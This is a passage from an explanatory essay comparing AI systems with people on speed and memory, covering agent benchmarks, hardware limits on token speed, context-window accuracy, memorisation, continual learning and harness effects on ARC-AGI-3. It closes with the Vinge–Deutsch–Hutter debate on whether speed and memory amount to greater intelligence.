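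Other studies from 2026 are smaller or rely on estimates. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on audit documents that would take an auditor an estimated 2 to 12 hours, not counting senior review or corrections. *Buildrix* (2026) compared agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks. The agents averaged 78 and the engineers 84, and 79% of the agents' runs passed, at an average cost of $0.58. Every engineer's result passed, but on at least two tasks the designers set the pass mark close to the engineer's own score. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of AI on every US occupation without timing anyone. It estimated that workers in 47% of occupations could use current models to save considerable time on at least half of what they do.

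### Where people are faster

An agent loses its speed advantage over people when it has to use a program's buttons and menus. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on tasks in ordinary software. The experts' averages ranged from 11 to 48 seconds, while one OpenAI computer-use model took four to six minutes. In *ComponentBench* (2026), agents took 3.7 to 21.5 times as long as people on short interface tasks.

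A person can move the mouse while looking for the next button, but an agent typically examines the screen, writes a new plan, makes one click and starts again. It may also repeat a failing step many times before stopping. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that calls to the model were the main source of delay, and that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the task required.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations on a computer-use benchmark, the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how long people take on the same tasks.

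### What limits serial speed

One limit on how fast a model writes is the time each multiplication takes, which produced the earlier estimate of 50 tokens a second on an older chip. Another is the time needed to move the weights. A chip keeps them in memory beside its processor and has to read them again for every new token. The limit for one copy on one chip is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory read per second / size of the active weights

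Active weights are the ones a model uses for a given token. If they take up 50 GB and the chip reads 8 TB a second, about the rate of Nvidia's B200, a copy of the model can write at most 160 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the processor would only spend more time waiting for data.

Developers can reduce how much the chip has to read per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. At one byte per weight, those 49 billion take up 49 GB, so the 50 GB in the example is realistic for a current flagship model. DeepSeek also offers speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. When the guesses are correct, the user gets several tokens from one reading of the weights.

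An operator can also divide the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Eight chips would each read 6.25 GB in 0.78 milliseconds, enough for 1,280 tokens a second if nothing else took time. But the chips have to combine their partial results many times per token. Suppose the model has a hundred layers with two exchanges each, and every exchange takes ten microseconds. The exchanges then add two milliseconds per token, which reduces the speed to about 360 tokens a second, only 2.25 times that of one chip. Eighty chips would raise the speed only to about 480, because the exchanges would still take two milliseconds.

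On real work the gain can be smaller still. Zeinali and colleagues ran a model with 27 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip and then on eight. The eight chips finished the GDPval tasks in 22% less time but used 3.24 times as much energy, and the work they produced was worth almost the same. Sequential tool calls and communication between the chips limited the improvement.

Some manufacturers build chips that store a model's weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster to read but holds less, so a large model needs many chips.

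### One fast system or many slower ones

After a chip reads a block of weights, it can use them for many users' tokens before reading the next block. This greatly increases throughput but slows each conversation. The chip also has to read each user's cache of intermediate results from the text so far, and this cache grows with the length of the conversation.

Suppose the weights take up 50 GB and each user's cache takes up 1 GB. With one user, the chip reads 51 GB per token and generates 157 tokens a second. With a hundred users, it reads 150 GB to generate one token for each of them, and does this 53 times a second. Each user gets a third of the previous speed, but the chip generates 5,300 tokens a second in total, 34 times as many. The chip costs the operator about the same either way, so each token is far cheaper. This gives companies a strong reason to sell many moderately fast conversations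 instead of a few very fast ones.

The same choice applies to copies of an agent. In this example, shutting down 99 of a hundred copies would make the remaining one only three times as fast. Present hardware therefore makes it much easier to add copies than to speed up a single copy, which favours Bostrom's collective superintelligence over his speed superintelligence.

### How copies can pool what they learn

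Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital copies have an advantage over people that doesn't depend on how fast each one thinks. Two copies of a network start with the same weights. If they learn from different material, a computer can average the changes to their weights so that each gains what the other learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and her student's brain has to adjust its own connections to learn from them.

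A complete update to 50 billion weights, at one byte each, contains 400 billion bits. A person would need more than 1,200 years to pass on that much at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second. This comparison overstates the systems' advantage, because most of those bits would not be separate pieces of knowledge, and a sentence can teach a lot to someone who already understands the subject.

Developers already use this method in training. Many copies of a model process different batches of text, and the software combines their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical. This is one reason a model can learn from more text than any person could read.

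After release, copies usually stop sharing in this way because their weights stay fixed. A thousand copies serving a thousand customers start with the same knowledge, but each learns about its own customer only from the text it is given. If one copy finds an error in a company's accounts, the others won't have that information unless the harness passes it to them in a note. Deployed copies therefore share new discoveries much as people do, through language, though they read and write it faster. A developer can later train a new version on records of the copies' work, and every copy of that version starts with whatever the training preserved.

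## Do today's systems have better memory than people?

Current systems can take in far more text at once than a person can hold in mind. Whether they also store more knowledge than a brain depends on what one counts. They still invent facts, and they usually retain little from their own work.

### Chunks and tokens

Human working memory holds four or five chunks, while the largest context windows hold a million tokens or more. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the size of a chunk depends on what the person knows, but a token is always a short piece of text, however much the model knows about the subject. A person who knows the abbreviations can hold the letters FBINATOCEO as three chunks (FBI, NATO and CEO), while someone who doesn't has to hold ten separate letters. An experienced analyst might hold "borrowed too much to buy a rival" as a single chunk, drawing on years of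 similar cases.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The analyst's month of reading, 160 hours at that pace, comes to 2.4 million words, or 3.2 million tokens. A million-token window would hold less than a third of it, so the assistant would need notes or searches for the rest.

### How accuracy falls as the window fills

A model can overlook text that fits in its window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks that ranged from 8,000 tokens to a million. On average, a model's score over lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than its score over lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and a version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. If a model's window was too short, the test cut out the middle of the text, so part of the average loss comes from text that some models never received.

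The loss also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scored 98 out of 100 at learning a task from examples when the researchers included the longest texts, but its retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. An analyst has a similar problem when looking for one year's profit among eight years of filings.

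GPT-6 Astra, a later model, does much better on a test of this kind. OpenAI reports that it scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a passage is easier than reasoning about many passages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts.

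Models can also lose information in short texts, depending on where it is. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. On texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models searched a long list of words for a particular sequence. Accuracy collapsed when sequences that nearly matched were scattered through the list, but recovered when they were close to the target.

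Other designs may handle long text better. *MSA* (2026) describes a system that picks out only the parts of its stored text that are relevant to each question. Its score fell by 8.8% as the text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, while the score of a standard version of the same small model had collapsed by the time the text reached 512,000 tokens.

Nobody could find one sentence in 750,000 words from memory, so even the weaker of these models are far better at this than an unaided person. But an analyst can search the filings on her computer, and a model that overlooks a figure in the middle of its context window may do worse than she does.

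### How much a brain and a model store

Bostrom's list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts reprints, includes an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits. The figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 extrapolated over a lifetime from experiments on how much people retain from text and pictures.

Estimates based on anatomy are much larger. Neuroscientists have estimated from the range of synapse sizes in rat brain tissue that one synapse can store about 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 sizes. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, so by this estimate it can store 470 trillion to 4,700 trillion bits.

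The usual estimate of how much a language model can memorise is about 3.6 bits per weight, from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help, and the researchers used this saving to measure memorisation. They added more strings until the total saving stopped growing, and divided that total by the number of weights.

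At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could hold 3.6 trillion bits. This is 3,600 times Landauer's figure for a person, but the synapse figure is 130 to 1,300 times the model's capacity.

The two human figures measure different things. Landauer counted what people can show they remember. The synapse figure is a physical capacity that includes everything a brain has learned, such as how to see and walk, and it may count the same information many times if groups of synapses store it together. The model's figure is a maximum for random strings, so it doesn't measure how much useful knowledge the model has.

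The model's figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated to a trillion weights from the models in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities, which had fewer than seven million each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment with random labels. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would hold about 800 times Landauer's figure.

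Because its capacity is limited, a model can't remember everything it reads in training. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens, or about 390 words, which contain roughly 2,000 bits of information at one bit per character. When the researchers trained models on more real text than they could memorise, the models began to learn general patterns instead of particular passages. A model trained this way can discuss more subjects than any one person has studied, but the assistant's word-for-word memory of the filings would have to come from its context window or from saved files.

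### Invented facts and mixed-up sources

When a model lacks the correct answer, it often produces a plausible one. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for its predecessor. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so 51% doesn't mean that half of all its answers were false.

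OpenAI gives a much lower rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.2% figure is hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that it changed to 2% on launch day and later back, and that two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI had not published the number of test questions.

Models also invent facts about documents they have just read. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included some questions about people or things that the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of these questions when the text was 32,000 tokens long and 12.4% when it was 128,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, the rates were 41.7% and 53.9%. All 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate overall with the longer text.

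A model may also recall a real fact but attribute it to the wrong source. The retrieval test with eight similar items comes close to measuring this error, since a model can fail it by returning the wrong item.

People make both kinds of mistake too, remembering events that never happened and forgetting who told them what. None of these figures comes with a human baseline, so they don't show whether people or models are more accurate. But speed makes a model's errors harder to manage. If the assistant took 5,000 figures from a month of documents and got 1% of them wrong, the analyst would have 50 errors to find and no indication of where they were.

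### Why the weights stay fixed

Experience changes a person's brain continually, but developers usually don't change a model's weights after training. One reason is that new training can damage old knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. As *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts, researchers showed in 1989 that a network trained on one task after another may overwrite what it learned first.

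In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one at a time. A typical fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. When the training only repeated each fact, the final model correctly answered just 1% of questions about the first nineteen. It correctly answered 46% when the training used 24 varied examples of each fact.

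How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before training. Some of the information was still in the weights, but the model could no longer use it to answer questions.

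Rehearsal of old material reduces forgetting. But according to earlier research that *CLaaS* (2026) cites, the problem gets worse as models get larger.

The other reason to leave weights alone is practical. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates test results, safety reviews and outside approvals that apply only to its exact weights. If an operator changes the weights, somebody has to repeat the checks. The paper argues that repeating them costs more than the computing time.

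Several methods published in 2026 are meant to make such updates safer. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes one from Google Research that gives a model a scheduled "sleep" phase. During this phase, the model moves recent information into unused weights instead of overwriting old ones, then trains on examples it generates. In one test, it learned a series of unfamiliar languages and lost almost nothing of the earlier ones.

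Researchers at Georgia Tech taught models about invented future events with a method called Synapse. One model, Gemma 3, answered 79% of questions correctly with Synapse and 54% with another method, according to Inc. Russia. For exact numbers, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, looking them up in a database still worked better.

*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November preprint in which a model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

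### Notes, searches and summaries

Most products get around fixed weights by saving text outside the model. Besides keeping notes, the harness can search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages into the window, which is called retrieval. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness can replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a bug failed. In its coding product, Codex, Astra can now keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier ones.

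To find out whether such systems learn, a test has to separate what they gained from experience from what they could already do. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system both with its earlier experience and with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one task, an agent answers forty questions about a database with obscure labels. An agent that works out the labels early needs fewer searches later, until the tables get new names halfway through and some of what it learned becomes wrong.

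Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with the full history of its work in its context window and no special memory system. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Agents often kept a mistaken early conclusion even after feedback contradicted it.

Notes are most useful when an old task comes back. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave models a series of grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule, and penalized them for wrong answers and for each worked example they requested. Puzzles returned later with the same rules but new grids. After the series, the researchers tested each model on familiar and new puzzles and compared its penalties with those of the same system with its memory wiped.

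| Model and method | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, replaying old examples | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, replaying old examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with updated weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the last saving on new puzzles is clearly different from zero. A month of work gives a human analyst a similar benefit. But Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had expert instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve this much from its own experience alone. Neither Qwen nor GLM is among the most capable models.

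*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments for someone in a particular job, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can save notes and skills. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Since an agent that fails the first assignment never gets to apply what it learned, these scores reflect general ability as well as learning.

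### What better memory did on ARC-AGI-3

Changing a model's memory can make a large difference even when its weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, the organisation whose grid puzzles Lenton and colleagues used. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level compared with the median among people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

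In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context. The two scores come from different effort settings, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at every setting.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
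|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness added 36 points at maximum effort and more than 60 with no reasoning effort. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness on runs that succeeded under both.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains the difference using tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The second harness keeps the reasoning and compacts older messages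 instead of deleting them.

Because the weights were identical, the result is strong evidence that memory arrangements can change performance, but it doesn't show the effect of memory alone. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the standard harness also put Astra in unfamiliar conditions. Retained reasoning gives a model the results of its earlier computation as well as a record of what it saw. The scoring probably widens the gap too, because an agent that forgets what it has tried will repeat actions and lose points for them. ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction.

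Better memory didn't bring Sol, the older model, up to Astra's level. With the same two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is still far below any of Astra's scores with the second harness, though most of Astra's published results come from a different set of games. Models also differed widely under the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Next Web and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

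A harness can do more than manage memory. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that scored 100% on the public games. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game, but it can also build a working model of the game's rules, test that model and use it to plan.

With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world.

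The human players could remember their own plans from one move to the next. The second harness kept Astra's reasoning, which gave Astra an ability the people already had, so the extra points are not evidence that its memory is better than a person's.

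## Would a faster mind with more memory be a smarter one?

GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 far better, with the same weights, when its harness kept more of its reasoning. People also do better with notes and an afternoon than from memory in ten minutes. Speed and memory clearly affect what a mind achieves, but it is less clear whether they can make it more intelligent.

Vinge thought that no amount of speed would give a mind an ability it lacked. The physicist David Deutsch argues that once a mind can explain things at all, its hardware limits only its speed and memory. Others think that a large enough difference in speed or memory is, in practice, much like a difference in kind.

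### A thousand years of a dog's thinking

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever have a single human-like insight.

It is hard to see how speed and memory alone would make a mind smarter. A dog whose mind ran fast enough to live through a thousand years of experience might learn a great many smells and routes, but nothing suggests that it would ever prove a theorem. A perfect memory would only let it remember all of that experience. The example shows that speed multiplies what a mind can already do but does not supply a missing ability.

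A dog could not understand a theorem however fast it thought, but the same limit applies to people only if some kind of insight is as far beyond them as a theorem is beyond a dog. The comparison doesn't show that such an insight exists, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Human brains have changed little in the past thousand years, yet in that time people discovered calculus, genetics and quantum mechanics.

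But millions of people made those discoveries by running experiments and teaching each other. One accelerated person in a closed room would have no such help. Vinge thought a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At a million times human speed, it would live through more than 2,700 years in a day. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

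Vinge's account of how people differ from animals complicates his own example. He wrote that animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. The human advantage here is a better method, but it results in greater speed, so an observer who saw only the results might not be able to tell a faster mind from one with a better method.

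Like Vinge, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes intelligence from speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) writes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. He admits that nobody can say exactly what makes the difference.

### Could people understand anything a machine could?

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, set out his argument in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. It depends on the idea of a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

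1. A brain is a universal computer, so the only limits its hardware places on thought are speed and memory.
2. People can raise both limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Specialised brain tissue is no exception. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on one part of the brain. That part affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could replace it.
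4. Therefore people and AGIs have the same range. Neither can understand something that the other could never understand.

Deutsch calls a mind with this range a universal explainer. The conclusion concerns what a mind could eventually understand, not how well it performs today. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Many cases would take a human brain longer than the age of the universe to solve.

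A machine could therefore be far ahead of unaided people even if Deutsch is right. His view also supports the argument from speed and memory in one respect, because it implies that no machine could have ideas that people could never understand, which would make a quality superintelligence in the strictest sense impossible.

He can also agree with Vinge about the dog. In his view, animal behaviour comes from a very sophisticated program in the genes, and a faster dog would run the same program. He thinks an ape lacks the program for a human intellect, and guesses that intricate changes to its neurons could supply that program, even though an ape has much less memory than a person.

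Patel questioned this sharp line with the example of a cat that wants to open a door. Without having seen anyone do it, the cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the door handle, and it seems to have formed a theory and tested it. If a cat can have limited creativity, Patel suggested, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also let it jump onto a door handle, without creativity. The disagreement matters because the fourth step works only if the ability to explain is all or nothing. If the ability comes in degrees, people may have a great deal of it but not all of it.

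#### Concepts out of reach

According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees believes that people may never be able to comprehend some ideas that extraterrestrials could, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. On this view, extra hardware would not help people, because the extraterrestrials' brains would be adapted to concepts that human brains are not.

Deutsch's answer, the third step, is to build an artificial version of whatever the human brain lacks. This works if the device gives its owner the concept, but it might only connect her to a machine that has the concept while she still lacks it. Similarly, a patient ten-year-old could follow a long enough list of instructions for designing a computer chip and produce a correct design without knowing why any part of it was there.

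Deutsch compares computers to pencil and paper, and quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But Einstein could read his notes and continue reasoning from them, while a person could do much less with a record of a trillion machine steps. If the new hardware merged with her brain so smoothly that she thought with all of it at once, she might understand the new idea. She would then be a larger mind, and might be unable to explain the idea to her former self.

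#### Can people add speed and memory to a brain?

Patel also disputed the second step. He did not accept that people could expand a brain's speed and memory easily and without limit.

The practical difficulties support his view. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Vinge was certain that just inserting a grid of fast receivers would not work. Faster input would also leave the person's output at about 10 bits a second.

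Hutter argues that the biological part of an augmented brain has a fixed capacity, so only the artificial part can keep growing, until the biological part becomes superfluous. People could then use augmentation to keep up with machines only by gradually becoming machines themselves.

#### Differences between people

Patel's last challenge was about ordinary human brains. He said that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and that people at this level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

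Deutsch answered that, apart from brain damage, the obstacle is software. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it, though nothing in his brain prevents him. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.8, which suggests a hardware cause. Deutsch thought the twins might share some unmeasured trait that leads adults to treat them alike.

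Whoever is right about the twins, Deutsch's answer weakens the use of his argument to show that only speed and memory matter in practice. He says that people whose brains have roughly the same speed and capacity differ greatly in ability because of their software. Two machines with identical hardware could differ greatly for the same reason, and a machine with better software than any person's would be ahead of people until they learned it.

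#### Finite memory as a limit of kind

A further objection is that no brain is really universal, because universality requires unlimited memory and a brain's memory is finite. People also cannot wipe their brains and load an entirely different program. If an idea has more interdependent parts than a mind can hold, that mind may be unable to grasp it, so limited memory could also limit the kinds of ideas a mind can understand.

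A defender of Deutsch can reply that the universal computer in Alan Turing's original theory also had a finite set of working parts. Only its tape had to be unlimited, and a person can always fetch more paper to serve as tape. This reply supports the claim about computing better than the claim about understanding. Someone who works through a thousand-page proof may confirm every line and still not see why the theorem is true, while a mind that could hold all the pages at once might see it.

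Machines are finite too, so they would have the same kind of limit, but a higher one. There could therefore be ideas that a machine grasps and an unaided person never does, even though the two differ only in memory.

### Is the "super" only in the equipment?

A more sweeping argument doesn't depend on universal computers. According to this argument, future machines would be "super-equipped", with faster processors, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge, but would not have a new kind of intelligence. A racing car likewise has more power than a bicycle, but both run on wheels.

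In this argument, intelligence is the ability to make conflicting or incomplete demands fit together under constraints, and there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this. A machine could apply the modes faster and to more material, but it could not find a ninth, even by redesigning itself.

The argument depends almost entirely on there being exactly eight modes. The modes are supposed to cover every combination of constraint and response. The constraints concern resources, information or structure, and a mind can respond by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising. Three constraints and four responses make twelve combinations, so reducing them to eight needs a further argument, as does the claim that both lists are complete. Nobody can describe a ninth mode, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because a dog could not describe what it lacks either.

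Even a correct count would not show that only equipment matters. Two sorting programs can both work only by comparing and swapping items, and one can still be thousands of times more efficient because it chooses those operations better. To sort a million items, a program that searches the whole remaining list for each next item makes about 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort, a standard method, makes fewer than 30 million on average. The argument already includes the possibility that a mind's modes are well or badly calibrated, and a better-calibrated mind thinks better at any given speed.

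Another part of the argument is that a machine's answer would be closer to noise than to intelligence if nobody could explain it to a person, even with unlimited time and background knowledge. Chess engines show the weakness of this test. An engine that wins every game has found good moves, whether or not anyone can explain them, because an engine playing random moves would lose.

### What changes when a mind speeds up

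Hutter examines speed directly. He argues that a speed explosion, in which computers quickly become much faster, need not bring about an intelligence explosion.

He imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants are scans of human brains. Its operator moves the simulation to a faster computer, so that everything in it speeds up equally. The inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks, weather and colleagues have sped up as much as their thoughts. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down, and the people outside look slower but no less clever. Those people see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them, even though the inhabitants have only the thoughts they would have had on the old computer.

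If the operator instead uses the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each one thinks as before, but the larger society may produce more inventions a year. Hutter doubts that adding inhabitants must lead to greater intelligence, because he sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

He then considers a single mind and its surroundings separately.

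| What speeds up | Effect on the mind's decisions |
|---|---|
| Mind and surroundings equally | None, apart from the pace |
| Surroundings only | More information for each decision, but less thought |
| Mind only | More thought for each decision, but less information |

The second row describes someone whose slow colleagues suddenly start answering immediately. She gets more done, and to her it is the same as if she had slowed down. The analyst's assistant belongs in the third row. It can think forty times as long about a filing in the same hour, but the filing still contains the same figures. Hutter expects the extra thought to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

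The assistant is therefore more intelligent if we measure its decisions per hour of the world's time, but exactly as intelligent as before if we measure them per hour of its own thinking. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

Also, more computation helps only if the mind's method can use it. Some programs, called anytime algorithms, give better answers the longer they run. Some of these eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning, but on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they level off below it. How far today's language models improve with more thinking time has to be determined by experiment.

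The task can also limit how much extra speed helps. A player who never loses at tic-tac-toe cannot improve by thinking faster. A program could play chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is too large to carry out, so a faster program can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

Hutter describes a theoretical agent called AIXI that would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computation. With unlimited speed, then, a single fixed method could be enough. No real computer can run AIXI, so a real mind has to limit how much it computes, and how well it thinks depends largely on how it does this.

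Hutter also writes that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, they could record the simulated world and play it back in slow motion to see what was happening. He thinks people are unlikely to be that close to the limit. Slow playback offers a way to tell a speed superintelligence, which would look like a capable person at work if slowed down enough, from a quality superintelligence, which might remain baffling at any speed. Unlike Vinge, Deutsch would expect the viewers to understand even a quality superintelligence eventually, with better tools.

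### When a better method beats a faster mind

In a note to his 2014 book, Bostrom points out that a person could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, though absurdly slowly. In that sense, a person can already solve every problem a machine can.

A slower mind may be able to finish the same computation as a faster one in principle, but that makes no practical difference if it needs a million years instead of a minute. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one of these operations a second without sleeping would need about 3,100 years to produce one token and more than a million years to produce a 300-word answer. Doing the computation would not help them understand the answer any better.

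This favours the view that enough speed amounts to quality. But the value of speed depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows in proportion to size, a machine a million times as fast can handle a problem a million times as large in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the size, it can handle one a thousand times as large. If each added item doubles the work, it can handle only about 20 more items, because doubling the work 20 times multiplies it by about a million.

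Suppose the analyst wants the most profitable combination of investments that fits within $10 million. Each investment is either in or out, so every extra one doubles the number of combinations. A program that checks 1,000 combinations a second can check every combination of 21 investments in an hour, and a program a million times as fast can do the same for 41. Even the faster program would need more than 36 years for 60 investments.

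A better method is to build a table of the best profit the program can get with each possible budget, in steps of $1,000, from the investments it has considered so far. The program considers one investment at a time and updates the table after each. There are 10,000 budgets and 60 investments, so it makes 600,000 entries. At the original speed of 1,000 steps a second, it finishes in ten minutes.

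The table also needs memory. Nobody could keep 10,000 running totals in their head, so people need paper or a computer to use the method. Larger storage can therefore make better methods usable, as well as preserve facts.

A fast mind of ordinary ability need not lose to a slow, clever one. An accelerated programmer facing 36 years of checking combinations would probably notice the problem on the first afternoon and spend some of her extra time finding a better method, which an accelerated dog would not do. Speed can make up for a poor method if a better one exists and the mind can discover it. For the travelling salesman problem, nobody knows a method that solves every case without a steep increase in work as cities are added. If a program can check every route through 20 cities, a millionfold speed-up lets it check every route through only 24 in the same time.

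Prediction has similar limits. According to research that Sotala (2016) reviews in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, predicting further ahead may require exponentially more computation and measurements. More thinking cannot replace missing measurements. Sotala accepts these limits but replies that people may be far from reaching them.

His evidence on expertise suggests that judgement depends less on weighing many options than on knowing which ones matter. Novices tend to work through the possibilities one by one and often still choose badly, because they don't know what is relevant. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the kind of fire and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, the firefighter imagines how a plan would turn out, using the same experience to see what could go wrong. A novice who thought forty times faster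 could consider forty times as many plans and still miss the important one.

Method also distinguished the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a contest in predicting world events. These "superforecasters" were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first year their error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5. One of their main techniques was to break a question into the things that would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no. This takes both time and skill, so a fast mind could do more of it, but only after learning to ask the right questions.

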